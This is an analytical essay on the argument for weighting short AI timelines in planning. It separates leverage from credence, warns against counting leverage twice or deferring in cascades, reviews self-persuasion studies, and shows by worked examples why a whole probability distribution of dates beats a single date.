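# Mistakes in applying the argument for acting as if AI timelines are short

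## What the argument says and what it permits

The argument for acting as if AI timelines are short is common among people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows when AI will become powerful enough to change civilisation. Some of them hold that they should plan for this to happen early, even if a late arrival is more probable, because their work would matter more if it came early. Families install smoke alarms for a similar reason. An alarm is useful only if there is a fire, so a family can install one without believing that the house will burn down, and installing it does not change the family's estimate of the chance of fire.

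### Timelines and leverage

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to the possible dates when transformative AI will arrive. Writers set different thresholds for "transformative", so their estimates often can't be compared directly. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets the threshold at civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims differed from ours, AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it.

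Timelines in this sense are a spread of probability over years, with some left over for the distant future. For simple arithmetic one can cut the spread in two. In a short world, transformative AI comes within a few years; in a long world, it comes later than that. A credence is the probability that a person really assigns to something, before any weighting by importance. Take someone with a credence of 25% in a short world and 75% in a long one. (Ord's own figure for the next five years, about one in five, is not far off.)

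Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. It is separate from the probability of that timeline, since a timeline can offer a lot of leverage or very little, however likely it is. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore treats the two separately.

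### The expected-value rule

To choose between actions, a planner takes each possible date, multiplies its probability by the value the action would have if AI arrived then, and adds up the products. She picks the action with the highest total. With p(t) for her credence in date t, and V(a, t) for the value of action a if t is the true date, the total is

EV(a) = Σ p(t) × V(a, t)

Short timelines have no special place in this formula. They come in through V. Suppose that V splits into two factors: the leverage L(t) that a perfectly suited effort would have at that date, and the fit f(a, t), a number from 0 to 1 for how well this particular action suits it. The sum is then Σ p(t) × L(t) × f(a, t). Now divide each product of credence and leverage by the total of all such products:

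w(t) = p(t) × L(t) / Σ p(s) × L(s)

The results add up to one, as probabilities do, and form the leverage-weighted distribution. Because the planner divides by the same total for every action, ranking actions by Σ w(t) × f(a, t) gives the same order as ranking them by expected value.

In the example, suppose leverage is three times as high in the short world. The short world gets 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the long world gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so each has a weight of 50% after rescaling.

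Two invented projects show how this can change a decision. The quick project, such as a set of security procedures for today's AI companies, has a fit of 0.8 in the short world and 0.3 in the long one. The slow project, such as a training programme for new researchers, has a long payoff time, meaning it takes years to have most of its effect. Its fit is 0.1 in the short world and 0.9 in the long one. The slow project wins easily on credences alone, by 0.70 to about 0.43, but the quick project wins narrowly on the leverage-weighted distribution, by 0.55 to 0.50.

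The split into leverage and fit is a convenience. If one kind of work has three times as much leverage in a short world as in a long one, and another kind has less, no single set of weights applies to both. The planner then has to return to the original sum and estimate V for each action and date.

### Where the argument comes from, and why leverage might be higher

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, posted an early version of the argument as a question on an online forum, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* His timelines had been shortening and he was rethinking his priorities. He suspected that there were general reasons, apart from the probabilities, to favour plans for either short or long timelines. For instance, if AI came soon, safety might be more neglected and his own work on it worth more. He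 was very unsure how the considerations balanced and said he was polling his readers. In the replies, he said he divided his effort between short and long timelines according to his credence in each, and thought he should "weight short timelines a bit more than credences alone would suggest".

An exchange in that thread illustrates leverage. Kokotajlo thought that short timelines made "warning shots" more likely, meaning smaller accidents that alert the world before a large one. A commenter objected that warning shots were outside his control. Kokotajlo replied that a black hole headed for Earth was also outside his control, yet he was justified in acting as if there were none, because he could do nothing about it if there were one. If the chance of success was 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, he would probably raise the overall chance more by working on the case with warning shots.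 Leverage in this sense depends on how much effort can change the outcome, so the black hole offers none despite the enormous stakes. This reason for ignoring it doesn't depend on evidence about whether one is coming.

The most common reason given for higher leverage in short worlds is neglect. If AI arrives in three years, those already working on safety will do a large share of all the work ever done on it. If it arrives in thirty, many others will have joined, and one more person's contribution will add less. Another reason is predictability. Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2028, the main companies, technologies and political leaders will probably be much the same as in 2026, while by 2035 any of these could have changed, so a plan for the earlier date can be more specific. People also argue that an early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time for precautions, so there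 is more risk to remove. But greater danger raises leverage only where somebody can reduce it, as the black hole example shows.

The size of the ratio is disputed. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) wrote the argument as an equation five years before Kokotajlo's question and collected numbers for it. He compared AI of roughly human level arriving within twenty years with the same AI arriving in twenty to seventy years. The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability of facing that case times the chance that the extra work solves the problem. He assumed that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/r, where r is all the effort the problem will receive before the world needs a solution.

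Cotton-Barratt then asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. The median answers were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late case would receive ten times as much effort in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case came out about three times as valuable. His second model assumed instead that work done today attracts more work later. It gave 0.66, which favours the late case. Both models still give the early case more weight than its credence of 18% (leaving aside the possibility of neither), with 77% under the first and 40% under the second.

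The individual answers varied far more than the medians suggest. In the first model, the early case has 0.7 times the leverage of the late one if we use the lowest figures for relevance and effort, and 90 times if we use the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates are weak evidence about the ratio today, because they were quick guesses made by a handful of people in 2015, with only five guesses for each leverage term. A decade later, Forethought argued that the best dates to aim at depend on the kind of work and on whether people have time or money to give.

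### What follows and what does not

If the ratio is above one, a planner should give short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies. Ord argues for taking the whole range of dates seriously, but he accepts this point. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against an early arrival by focusing "somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant".

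Some versions of the advice sound much stronger. *Timelines to AGI*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, includes the line "act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI about as capable as a person in every area.) Because of the word "could", the literal meaning is that people should give the possibility appropriate weight, which the expected-value rule supports. If a reader takes the line to mean that everyone should plan on AGI within months, the rule supports it only for people who think AGI is very likely to arrive that soon or who have enormous leverage during those months.

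The tilt doesn't change the forecast. The person in the example still thinks there is a 75% chance that AI comes later, so she should turn down an even bet on the short world. Her 50% is a guide to where her effort does good. News about AI progress could be a good reason to change her 25%, but learning that her work would be especially useful in a short world could not, because the usefulness of her work isn't evidence about when AI will arrive.

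She also has no deadline. The short scenario covers a range of dates, and half of her weight falls after all of them. If she counts nothing after the short period ends, she will score the quick project at 0.8 and the slow one at 0.1, a ratio of eight to one. Including the later dates makes the ratio eleven to ten.

The sum also includes any harm a project does in long worlds. Suppose the quick project uses up money or goodwill that people would want later, so that its fit in the long world drops from 0.3 to 0.1. Its weighted score then falls from 0.55 to 0.45, below the slow project's 0.50. A planner who looked only at the short world would see no change, because the quick project is as good there as before, even though she thinks she will probably end up in the long world.

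People with the same credences can have reason to plan for different timelines, because their leverage depends on their skills, seniority and contacts. One respondent to Kokotajlo's question expected to have little influence in extremely short timelines, and therefore leaned towards arrivals between four and twenty-five years away. If such a person has half as much leverage in the short world as in the long one, a 25% credence in the short world becomes a weight of 14%. Another participant, who saw technical insight as the most likely route to influence, told Kokotajlo not to expect those conclusions to apply to everyone, even given similar reasoning.

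A conclusion about how a field should divide its effort also doesn't settle what each member should do. A field's portfolio is all the effort and money it spends on a problem. Cotton-Barratt thought his argument might favour a portfolio with separate efforts for early and late arrival, and saw no need for the field to choose between them. Whether a particular person should shift her work towards short timelines depends on marginal value, which is the good that the next person or dollar does, given what others are already doing. If a thousand people have already made that shift, she may do more good elsewhere, even though her credences about timelines haven't changed.

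### When the weighting makes little difference

The closer a decision was to begin with, the more likely the weighting is to change it. Of the two projects above, the quick one is better whenever the short world has a weight of more than about 46%. A credence of 25% would therefore favor the slower project, but adjusting for leverage raises the weight to 50%, which favors the quick one.

If the credence starts at 60% instead and the ratio stays at three, the short world gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the long world gets 0.4. After rescaling, the short world has 82% of the weight. This shift of 22 percentage points is nearly as large as the 25 points in the first example, and it might matter to a funder dividing a budget. But 60% is already above the threshold for choosing the quick project, so someone choosing between the two projects would pick the quick one with or without the reweighting.

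One such person is among the three forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and gives a 60% probability that an "automated coder" will arrive by January 2030. This means an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. That is a lower bar than transformative AI, and the forecast assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Still, anyone who gives short timelines a probability that high has little need of the argument from leverage, and a critic who wants to change that person's plans will mostly have to argue about the forecast.

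The weights on the short world for a few combinations are as follows.

| Credence in the short world | Leverage half as high as in the long world | Leverage three times as high | Leverage ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 53% |
| 25% | 14% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 43% | 82% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

The exception in the 60% row is a person whose leverage is only half as high in the short world. Their weight drops to 43%, just under the threshold, so they should switch to the slow project even though they think AI will probably come soon. At a credence of 90%, none of these ratios would change the choice. At 10%, the choice depends on the ratio. Two people who agree about when AI is likely to arrive, but put their leverage at opposite ends of the table, get weights of 5% and 53%.

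## Acting as if AI is near and coming to believe it

Someone can think there is a 25% chance that AI timelines are short and still give that possibility half the weight in her plans. Nothing is wrong with that as long as she remembers which number is her forecast. She goes wrong if she starts to treat the 50% as her forecast, which can happen without her deciding to.

### Belief and acceptance

Around 1990 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. A person believes a claim when she takes it to be true, and her beliefs normally follow her evidence whether or not she likes the result. She accepts a claim when she adopts it as a premise for deciding what to do. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* quotes Cohen's definition of accepting as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something, and gives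 the example of a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent while believing on the evidence that he is guilty.

The lawyer can drop the premise when she goes home. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that accepting a claim differs from merely supposing it or pretending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Bratman's in which someone believes a claim without accepting it. You may believe that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be so bad, refuse to take its stability for granted until you have checked it. The stakes change what you act on without changing your belief about the ladder.

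The argument from leverage has the same form. A planner can give short timelines a weight of 50% when she divides up her working year, or a team can adopt "AI arrives within three years" as the premise of one project. Neither requires anyone to believe the figure or the date. If the planner also raises her credence in short timelines because she would have more leverage if they were true, she counts leverage twice in her expected-value calculation.

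The context matters for another reason too. Leverage belongs to a particular kind of effort, so a weight that is right for choosing research may be wrong for private decisions such as how much to save. The planner's forecast, by contrast, should be the same wherever she uses it. One rough way to find out which number she has in mind is to ask about a bet. On the standard approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person's credence in a claim is the most she would pay for a ticket that returns one dollar if the claim is true. The planner should pay up to 25 cents for a ticket on the short world. If she would pay 50, her planning weight has become her forecast. (Real bets on transformative AI are messier, since a dollar might be worth much more or much less once it arrives.)

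Most philosophers hold that people can't believe something just because it would be useful. If they're right, the planner can't simply choose to believe that AI is near, but she can still come to believe it by misreading a number, trusting someone else's number, or spending years arguing one side.

### Weighting the same odds twice

A 25% credence in the short world is odds of 1 to 3. If leverage is three times as high there, the planner multiplies the odds by three and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. The rule permits her to do this only once. But suppose that six months later she misremembers the 50% as her forecast and multiplies by three again. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. Another round makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. She has gone from thinking AI will probably come later to being nearly certain that it will come soon, without learning anything about AI.

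With a higher ratio, her forecast rises faster. At ten to one, it goes from 25% to 97% in two rounds. The same error can also shift a forecast towards long timelines. Someone who starts at 25% but has half as much leverage if timelines are short as if they are long should give short timelines a weight of 14%. If he mistakes that weight for his forecast and repeats the step, he gets 8%.

The slip is easy to make partly because multiplying odds by a ratio is the correct way to learn from evidence. Under Bayes' rule, people multiply their odds by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and they can repeat this for each new piece of evidence. The leverage ratio looks like an evidence ratio on paper, but it measures how useful an action is, and using it a second time adds no information.

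An ambiguous sentence is enough to cause this mistake. "I'm at fifty-fifty on AI in the next few years" could be a forecast or a description of how somebody divides her time. A funder who asks applicants for their timelines may receive some answers of each kind, average them, and then shift the average towards shorter timelines because grants would matter more if AI came soon. Each person has used the number sensibly, given what they took it to mean.

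This does damage only when it changes her decision. In the earlier example, the quick project beats the slow one at a weight of 50%, so a second round doesn't change that choice. But suppose she could also choose an emergency project with a fit of 1 in the short world and 0 in the long one, such as a set of plans that only today's companies could use. At a weight of 50%, it scores 0.50 against the quick project's 0.55, so she should not take it. At 75%, it scores 0.75 against about 0.68, so she does. She has then put all her effort into a project that, by her original estimate, has a three in four chance of being useless.

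A listener can reverse the weighting only if he knows the ratio. If a colleague reports 50% and says that she multiplied her odds by three, he can divide the odds by three and recover the original 25%. The 50% also isn't much use to him for planning, because it reflects her leverage and his may be different. This is a practical reason to report the two factors separately, as Forethought does.

None of this shows how often people weight twice, and it would be unfair to assume that a confident advocate of short-timeline work has done so. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that most people should focus on short timelines, but he keeps his probabilities separate from his reasons for thinking that short timelines offer more leverage. He gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years,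 and a 50% chance that it will be within five. A reader who discounted his 50% as an inflated planning weight would be making the opposite mistake.

### Other people's forecasts as evidence

Most people lack the time or knowledge to forecast AI themselves, so they defer, at least partly, to those who can. This is reasonable, but it goes wrong when the people they defer to have been deferring to one another, because what looks like several opinions may then be one opinion repeated. This is usually called a deference cascade.

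Suppose four forecasters each privately think there is a 25% chance that AI timelines are short. The first publishes her planning weight, 50%, without labeling it as one. The others then publish in turn, each giving the midpoint between his own estimate and the average of the figures already published. They publish 38%, 34% and 33%. A newcomer who reads all four figures sees an average of 39% and reassuring agreement, though none of the forecasters initially believed the chance was above 25%. Had the last three published only their own estimates, the average would have been 31%, and the first figure would have stood out.

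Greenblatt takes a precaution of this sort. In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, he says he usually states probabilities "somewhat closer to my non-deference view", meaning what he would think without adjusting for others' opinions, to avoid contributing to a cascade. Adjusting fully makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, though it also raises his probability that AI will arrive very early. He doesn't think the adjustment makes much difference.

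A forecast from before deference is more useful to other forecasters, because it adds something they don't already have, but it is a worse guide for anyone who wants to act on a single number, since the forecaster himself would act on the adjusted one. A reader who takes Greenblatt's headline figure as his final view will think his median is slightly earlier than it is. Greenblatt also admits that he can't fully separate his views before and after deference, because his own view grew out of conversations with many people. Stating a figure from before deference also doesn't prevent the first forecaster's mistake of publishing a weight as if it were a credence.

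His comment shows that a prominent forecaster takes the danger of cascades seriously enough to change how he reports his views, but it doesn't measure how much deference has moved the field's estimates, or in which direction.

### What arguing for a position does to belief

People who work on scenarios where AI arrives soon usually have to make a case for that work to funders, new recruits and others. They only need to argue that the work would be valuable if AI came soon, but in practice it is easier to persuade people that AI is coming soon. Someone who repeats that argument every week may come to believe it.

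The best evidence on how this affects belief comes from competitive debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, any later difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment and its effects.

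The researchers questioned debaters at the start of the tournament, after they had prepared but before anyone spoke, and after the debate. They asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, the statement concerned the share of British respondents in a 2018 poll who thought that the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. The researchers also asked how likely teams on the same side were to win in the other rooms, to measure confidence in the case rather than in one's own skill. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize.

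Before the debate began, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards its own case. Their confidence differed by 5.9 points. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the gaps were 5.1 points in factual beliefs and 7.9 points in confidence, and neither change was statistically significant. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

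The pattern was less clear in how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides showed no significant difference before the debate and a small one after it. The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the median years of experience and about 4 among those with more, but the two groups were alike in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that selective publication of striking results may partly explain the difference.

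The main finding held up when Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with several other statistical models in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*. The gap in factual beliefs was still 6.2 points after they adjusted for debaters' initial beliefs. But they disagree with the original team about which debaters changed their beliefs. Compared with the opening survey, debaters who argued for a motion shifted 9.3 points towards it, while those who argued against it showed no detectable shift away. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead compared both sides with the tournament's adjudicators, who argued for neither, and concluded that the two sides had moved equally. The two teams reached different conclusions because they used different baselines, and the data don't show which baseline is right.

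Cognitive-dissonance theory holds that people feel discomfort when they act against their opinions, and often relieve it by changing the opinion. The effect should be stronger when they freely chose to act that way. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports a much larger test of this, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view after being told they were free to refuse, some wrote one with little choice, and others wrote on a neutral subject. Free choice made no significant difference, so the theory's central prediction failed. But people who had argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who had written the neutral essay. Arguing for a view therefore seems to change people's attitudes, even if dissonance is a poor explanation of why.

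Schwardmann and colleagues found signs of a simpler explanation, that debaters work harder to find arguments for their own side and then don't correct for having done so. This explanation fits planning for short timelines fairly well. Someone who spends her days on what would happen if AI arrived in 2028 will learn many reasons why it might arrive then.

If the planner shifts by the full 7 points, her credence goes from 25% to 32% and her leverage-weighted figure from 50% to about 59%. That is a generous assumption, because the 7 points are the gap between two groups who were arguing opposite sides. Applying the leverage weight twice would have raised the weighted figure to 75%. On this evidence, making the case for short timelines biases a forecast by a few points, while confusing a weight with a credence can move it by tens of points. But the debaters had only fifteen minutes to prepare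 and no reason to care about the motion a week later. A career spent on one scenario could have a larger effect, and a two-day experiment can't measure how much larger.

Soter thinks that accepting a claim over a long period can change a person's beliefs even when nobody intends it. To accept a claim, she argues, people hold back the effects that a contrary belief would normally have on their reasoning, much as they might hold back the expression of an emotion. This takes effort, and it is much harder across a whole life than in a limited setting such as a courtroom, where it is fairly easy. People who are tired or distracted are likely to fall back on what they really believe, so over an afternoon the usual failure is to forget the premise. Over years, the accepted premise changes what they pay attention to and which evidence they gather, and their beliefs may follow. Soter infers this long-term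 effect from how acceptance works and offers no measurements of it.

### Yudkowsky's objection to convenient assumptions

Some people think that assuming something for practical reasons is dangerous from the start. The best-known version of this case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and unusually pessimistic writer on the risks of advanced AI. In a post on 1 April 2022, he proposed, with some dark humour, that humanity should aim to "die with dignity". He imagined a reader who has a clever plan for saving the world and good reasons to think it would fail. The reader asks whether they should act as if the plan will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't.

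Yudkowsky said no. He argued that a person who reasons from something she thinks false is solving the problems of an easier world than the real one. If humanity survives, he expected it to be because something unforeseen went well and some people were able to use it, having kept an accurate picture of their bad situation. Good surprises happen, but rarely the one a given person has bet on. He added that plans built on such assumptions tend to do active harm, because their inventors have a ready-made reply to every criticism, and that they draw resources away from better work.

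His most general point was that people who allow themselves one such assumption go on to make more, and seldom keep count. When they meet the next unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. He thought that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once in her life.

Suppose a plan rests on five assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are. None of them looks reckless alone, but the probability that all five are true is only about 3% (0.5^5). If the plan works only in that case, it must do 32 times as much good there as a plan that works regardless, just to have the same expected value. Some plans might do that much good. But someone who has stopped keeping track of her assumptions won't check whether her plan does, because she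 thinks she has made only a few reasonable simplifications.

Planning for a short world differs from what Yudkowsky had in mind in two ways. First, a 25% chance of a short world is substantial, while his reader was clinging to a hope that was almost certainly false. Second, most people who plan for a short world would prefer AI to take longer, so they aren't assuming an early arrival to avoid despair. The leverage-weighted distribution also always gives the long world some weight, so a planner who uses it properly isn't assuming any date.

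His objection does apply to the next steps. A specific plan for short timelines often relies on more than an early date. It may also need one particular company to be in the lead, the technology to resemble today's, that company's leaders to listen to their safety staff, and the government not to intervene. If each of those has an even chance, given the ones before it, the plan addresses a scenario with a probability of about 1.6%, and the planner who says she is "working on the 25% case" is off by a factor of sixteen. She may have picked each condition because her work would matter most if it held. The leverage argument encourages that reasoning, but the rule allows it only if she multiplies by the probability of each condition she adds.

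A planner can also give up on long timelines in the way Yudkowsky describes. She might reason, "If AI comes in 2045, nothing I do now will matter, so I may as well assume it won't," which has the same form as his reader's excuse. If nothing she did now would matter in that case, she could reasonably ignore late dates, just as she could ignore a black hole that nobody can stop. But for most kinds of work that claim is an exaggeration, and she has no reason to correct it once she has stopped thinking about 2045.

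### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks, largely agreeing about strategy but disagreeing about the frame of mind. His model is a player losing at the card game Magic: The Gathering. Playing cautiously would only make her lose more slowly, so a good player works out which cards could still save her, her "outs", and plays as though one of them is coming, while knowing that she will probably lose. In the philosophers' terms, she accepts that the card will come without believing it.

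Ladish conceded that his slogan risked encouraging people to condition on "comfortable improbabilities", but he distinguished convenient assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thought it legitimate to choose one of them and work on it, even if the others look unlikely. He advised people who can't identify a real out to look for one rather than settle for the nearest thing to it.

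This is a good reply for work on necessary parts. If every route to safety requires better ways of detecting deception by AI systems, then research on detection is worth doing however the other parts turn out, and the researcher doesn't have to pretend they will turn out well. But survival doesn't depend on AI arriving soon, so an early arrival isn't an out. It is closer to a threat the opponent may be holding, which a careful player guards against without being sure it is there.

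Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways AI might go well, so a person who plays for the outs she can see may ruin others she never noticed. Another commenter pointed out that one possible out is that things are less bad than they look, and that a player in that position does better with ordinary sound moves than with desperate ones. Likewise, someone who might be wrong about how soon AI is coming has reason to keep some effort in work that is useful whether it comes soon or late.

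The game also ends within the hour, and the player then finds out whether the card was there. These clear limits and quick feedback make the game a favourable case for acceptance, but somebody who spends a decade acting on a premise about AI has neither.

The disagreement about motivation is partly a matter of temperament. Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for him personally, but much less confident that his own would suit people in general. He mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing repeatedly that every plan would fail. Anecdotes like this can't show which attitude produces better work, but they suggest that people who share a grim forecast can motivate themselves with different slogans.

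One of Greenblatt's reasons for focusing on short timelines is that it is easier to operate in "near mode", the concrete and practical way people think about things close at hand. He expects this to help, mostly by avoiding biases. This is plausible, because a team that asks what it would do if a company automated its research next year has to name people and systems, and will find out quickly if its plan makes no sense, whereas a team planning for the 2040s can stay vague for a long time without anyone noticing.

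Greenblatt expects this but doesn't cite a test of it. If he is right, the benefit comes from assuming a near date during an exercise, and someone who gives that date a 10% chance could benefit as much as someone who gives it 90%. The risk is that detail makes a scenario feel more probable, although each added detail can only make it less so. An account of how AI arrives next year, with a named company and a sequence of events, is less probable than the claim that AI arrives next year.

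### Have forecasts become too short?

Recent AI forecasts are evidence against the idea that many people have slid from planning for fast progress to believing in it, since that would probably have made their forecasts too high. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

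This counts heavily against the suspicion that the people who talk about fast AI progress have, as a group, talked themselves into a fantasy. It is also a reason to revise some predicted arrival dates. Suppose the planner judges that progress this fast was twice as likely in a short world as in a long one. Her odds go from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, and her credence rises from 25% to 40%. With the same leverage ratio of three, her planning weight rises from 50% to 67%. Doubling her odds looks like the illegitimate second weighting, but the multiplier came from news about AI, so she may believe the result.

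Todd's scoring is weaker evidence about whether anyone's date for transformative AI is right. He could score only what people were able to check by the autumn of 2026, and an arrival date depends on how much remains to be done as well as how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI is four steps away and that progress is one step a year, so she expects it in four years. If it is really twelve steps away and progress is two steps a year, it will take six years. She will have expected it too early even though she underestimated the speed of progress. If she was right about the four steps, it will take two years, and she will have expected it too late.

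The scores also don't rule out that some people drifted towards believing AI is near. A forecaster whose evidence supported 40% might have started at 20%, moved up to 30% by mixing with enthusiasts, and still looked too cautious. The drift would have made her more accurate only by luck, since the enthusiasts would have raised her estimate even in a year when AI made no progress. The groups that Todd compared are also broad, and most members of the public have never planned around leverage. Company leaders do argue in public for rapid progress, and they expected it to be faster than it was. Self-persuasion could explain that, but so could salesmanship or a small, ordinary forecasting error.

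To detect the slide from acting as if AI is near to believing it directly, researchers would have to record the same people's forecasts before and after they took up work aimed at short timelines. Even then, a simple comparison would mislead, because people who already expect AI soon are the most likely to choose that work. The debating study avoided this problem by randomly assigning the positions people argued for, but hardly anyone would agree to have their career assigned at random.

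## Replacing a range of dates with a single date

Someone who keeps her forecast separate from her planning weights can still lose most of the forecast's information by reducing it to a single year. "My timelines are 2030" is easy to say and remember, but people who say it usually mean that 2030 is somewhere in the middle of a wide range. A plan made for 2030 may work badly for the other years in that range.

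### Mode, median and interval

The mode of a forecast is its most probable year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability. On a symmetrical curve with one peak, the mode and the median are the same year. Forecasts of AI are right-skewed, because AI can't arrive in the past but might arrive very late. The curve rises quickly to its peak and then takes decades to fall, so the median comes after the mode.

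In *Broad Timelines*, Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The probability curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also split the probability across American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term was therefore the most likely, but Kokotajlo gave a slightly higher probability, 37%, to such AI arriving after it.

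Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is broader. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Both men think AI could plausibly come within about three years but could also plausibly come after 2050, though their medians are eight years apart and they are forecasting slightly different events.

No single number summarizes either forecast well. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five. That window fell within the next presidential term, so Kokotajlo gave it at most 35%. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears the whole curve explained and concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "four years".

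### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people's forecasts should be about this wide, because informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world and draw on insights from more fields than any one person can judge. Someone with a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree with her understand the question better than she does, but Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time.

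Each expert's own forecast also covers a wide range of dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

The argument is weaker for someone with good reason to trust one forecaster over another. Todd scored recent predictions and found that track records differ, and people who have done better deserve more weight. He also says that anyone who had taken company leaders' "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well, which suggests a way to turn a single date back into a range.

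Some of the public disagreement about timelines may come from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One person says that AI could transform the world in a few years and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but the two claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

People with a broad forecast aren't entitled to pick the date they like best from it. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The mayor can't wait for the uncertainty to be resolved either, since that may not happen until the eruption starts.

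### Planning for one date and planning for all of them

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2047, so the average date is 2037. Judged by that date, a project that will be ready in 2031 is certain to be in time and one that will be ready in 2040 is certain to be late, but each actually has a one-half chance of being in time. A plan's value at the average date generally differs from its average value across the possible dates. The two are equal when each year of delay in AI's arrival changes the plan's value by the same amount, but few plans are like that. Many are worth a lot if they finish in time and little if they don't. Using the median instead of the average has the same problem.

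Suppose a project begins at the start of 2026 and takes five years to pay off. It is worth 10 units if AI arrives after the start of 2031 and nothing if AI arrives sooner. An alternative project takes one year and is worth 4 units on the same terms. Ord reports that the chance of AI arriving by some point in 2030 was 50% in Kokotajlo's forecast, rising to 63% by January 2033. On that forecast, the five-year project had between a 37% and 50% chance of paying off in time, say 45%, and the one-year project had a chance of about 90%. On Ord's forecast, the five-year project has a chance of about 80%.

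| How the planner judges | Five-year project | One-year project |
|---|---|---|
| By Kokotajlo's mode, 2028 | 0 | 4 |
| By Kokotajlo's median, 2030 | 0 | 4 |
| By Kokotajlo's whole distribution | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| By Ord's whole distribution | 8 | almost 4 |

Someone who plans for either single date rejects the five-year project, but would slightly prefer it if they used the whole of the same forecast. At 37%, the two options would be about equally good.

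Greater leverage under short timelines can reverse the result. If timely work does three times as much good when AI arrives before 2031, the one-year project scores about 7.2 on Kokotajlo's distribution, while the five-year project stays at 4.5. On Ord's distribution, the five-year project still scores higher, at 8 compared with at most 5.6 for the one-year project. So a planner may have a good reason to drop the five-year project, but that depends on her leverage and the spread of her forecast, not on whether the project ends before 2030.

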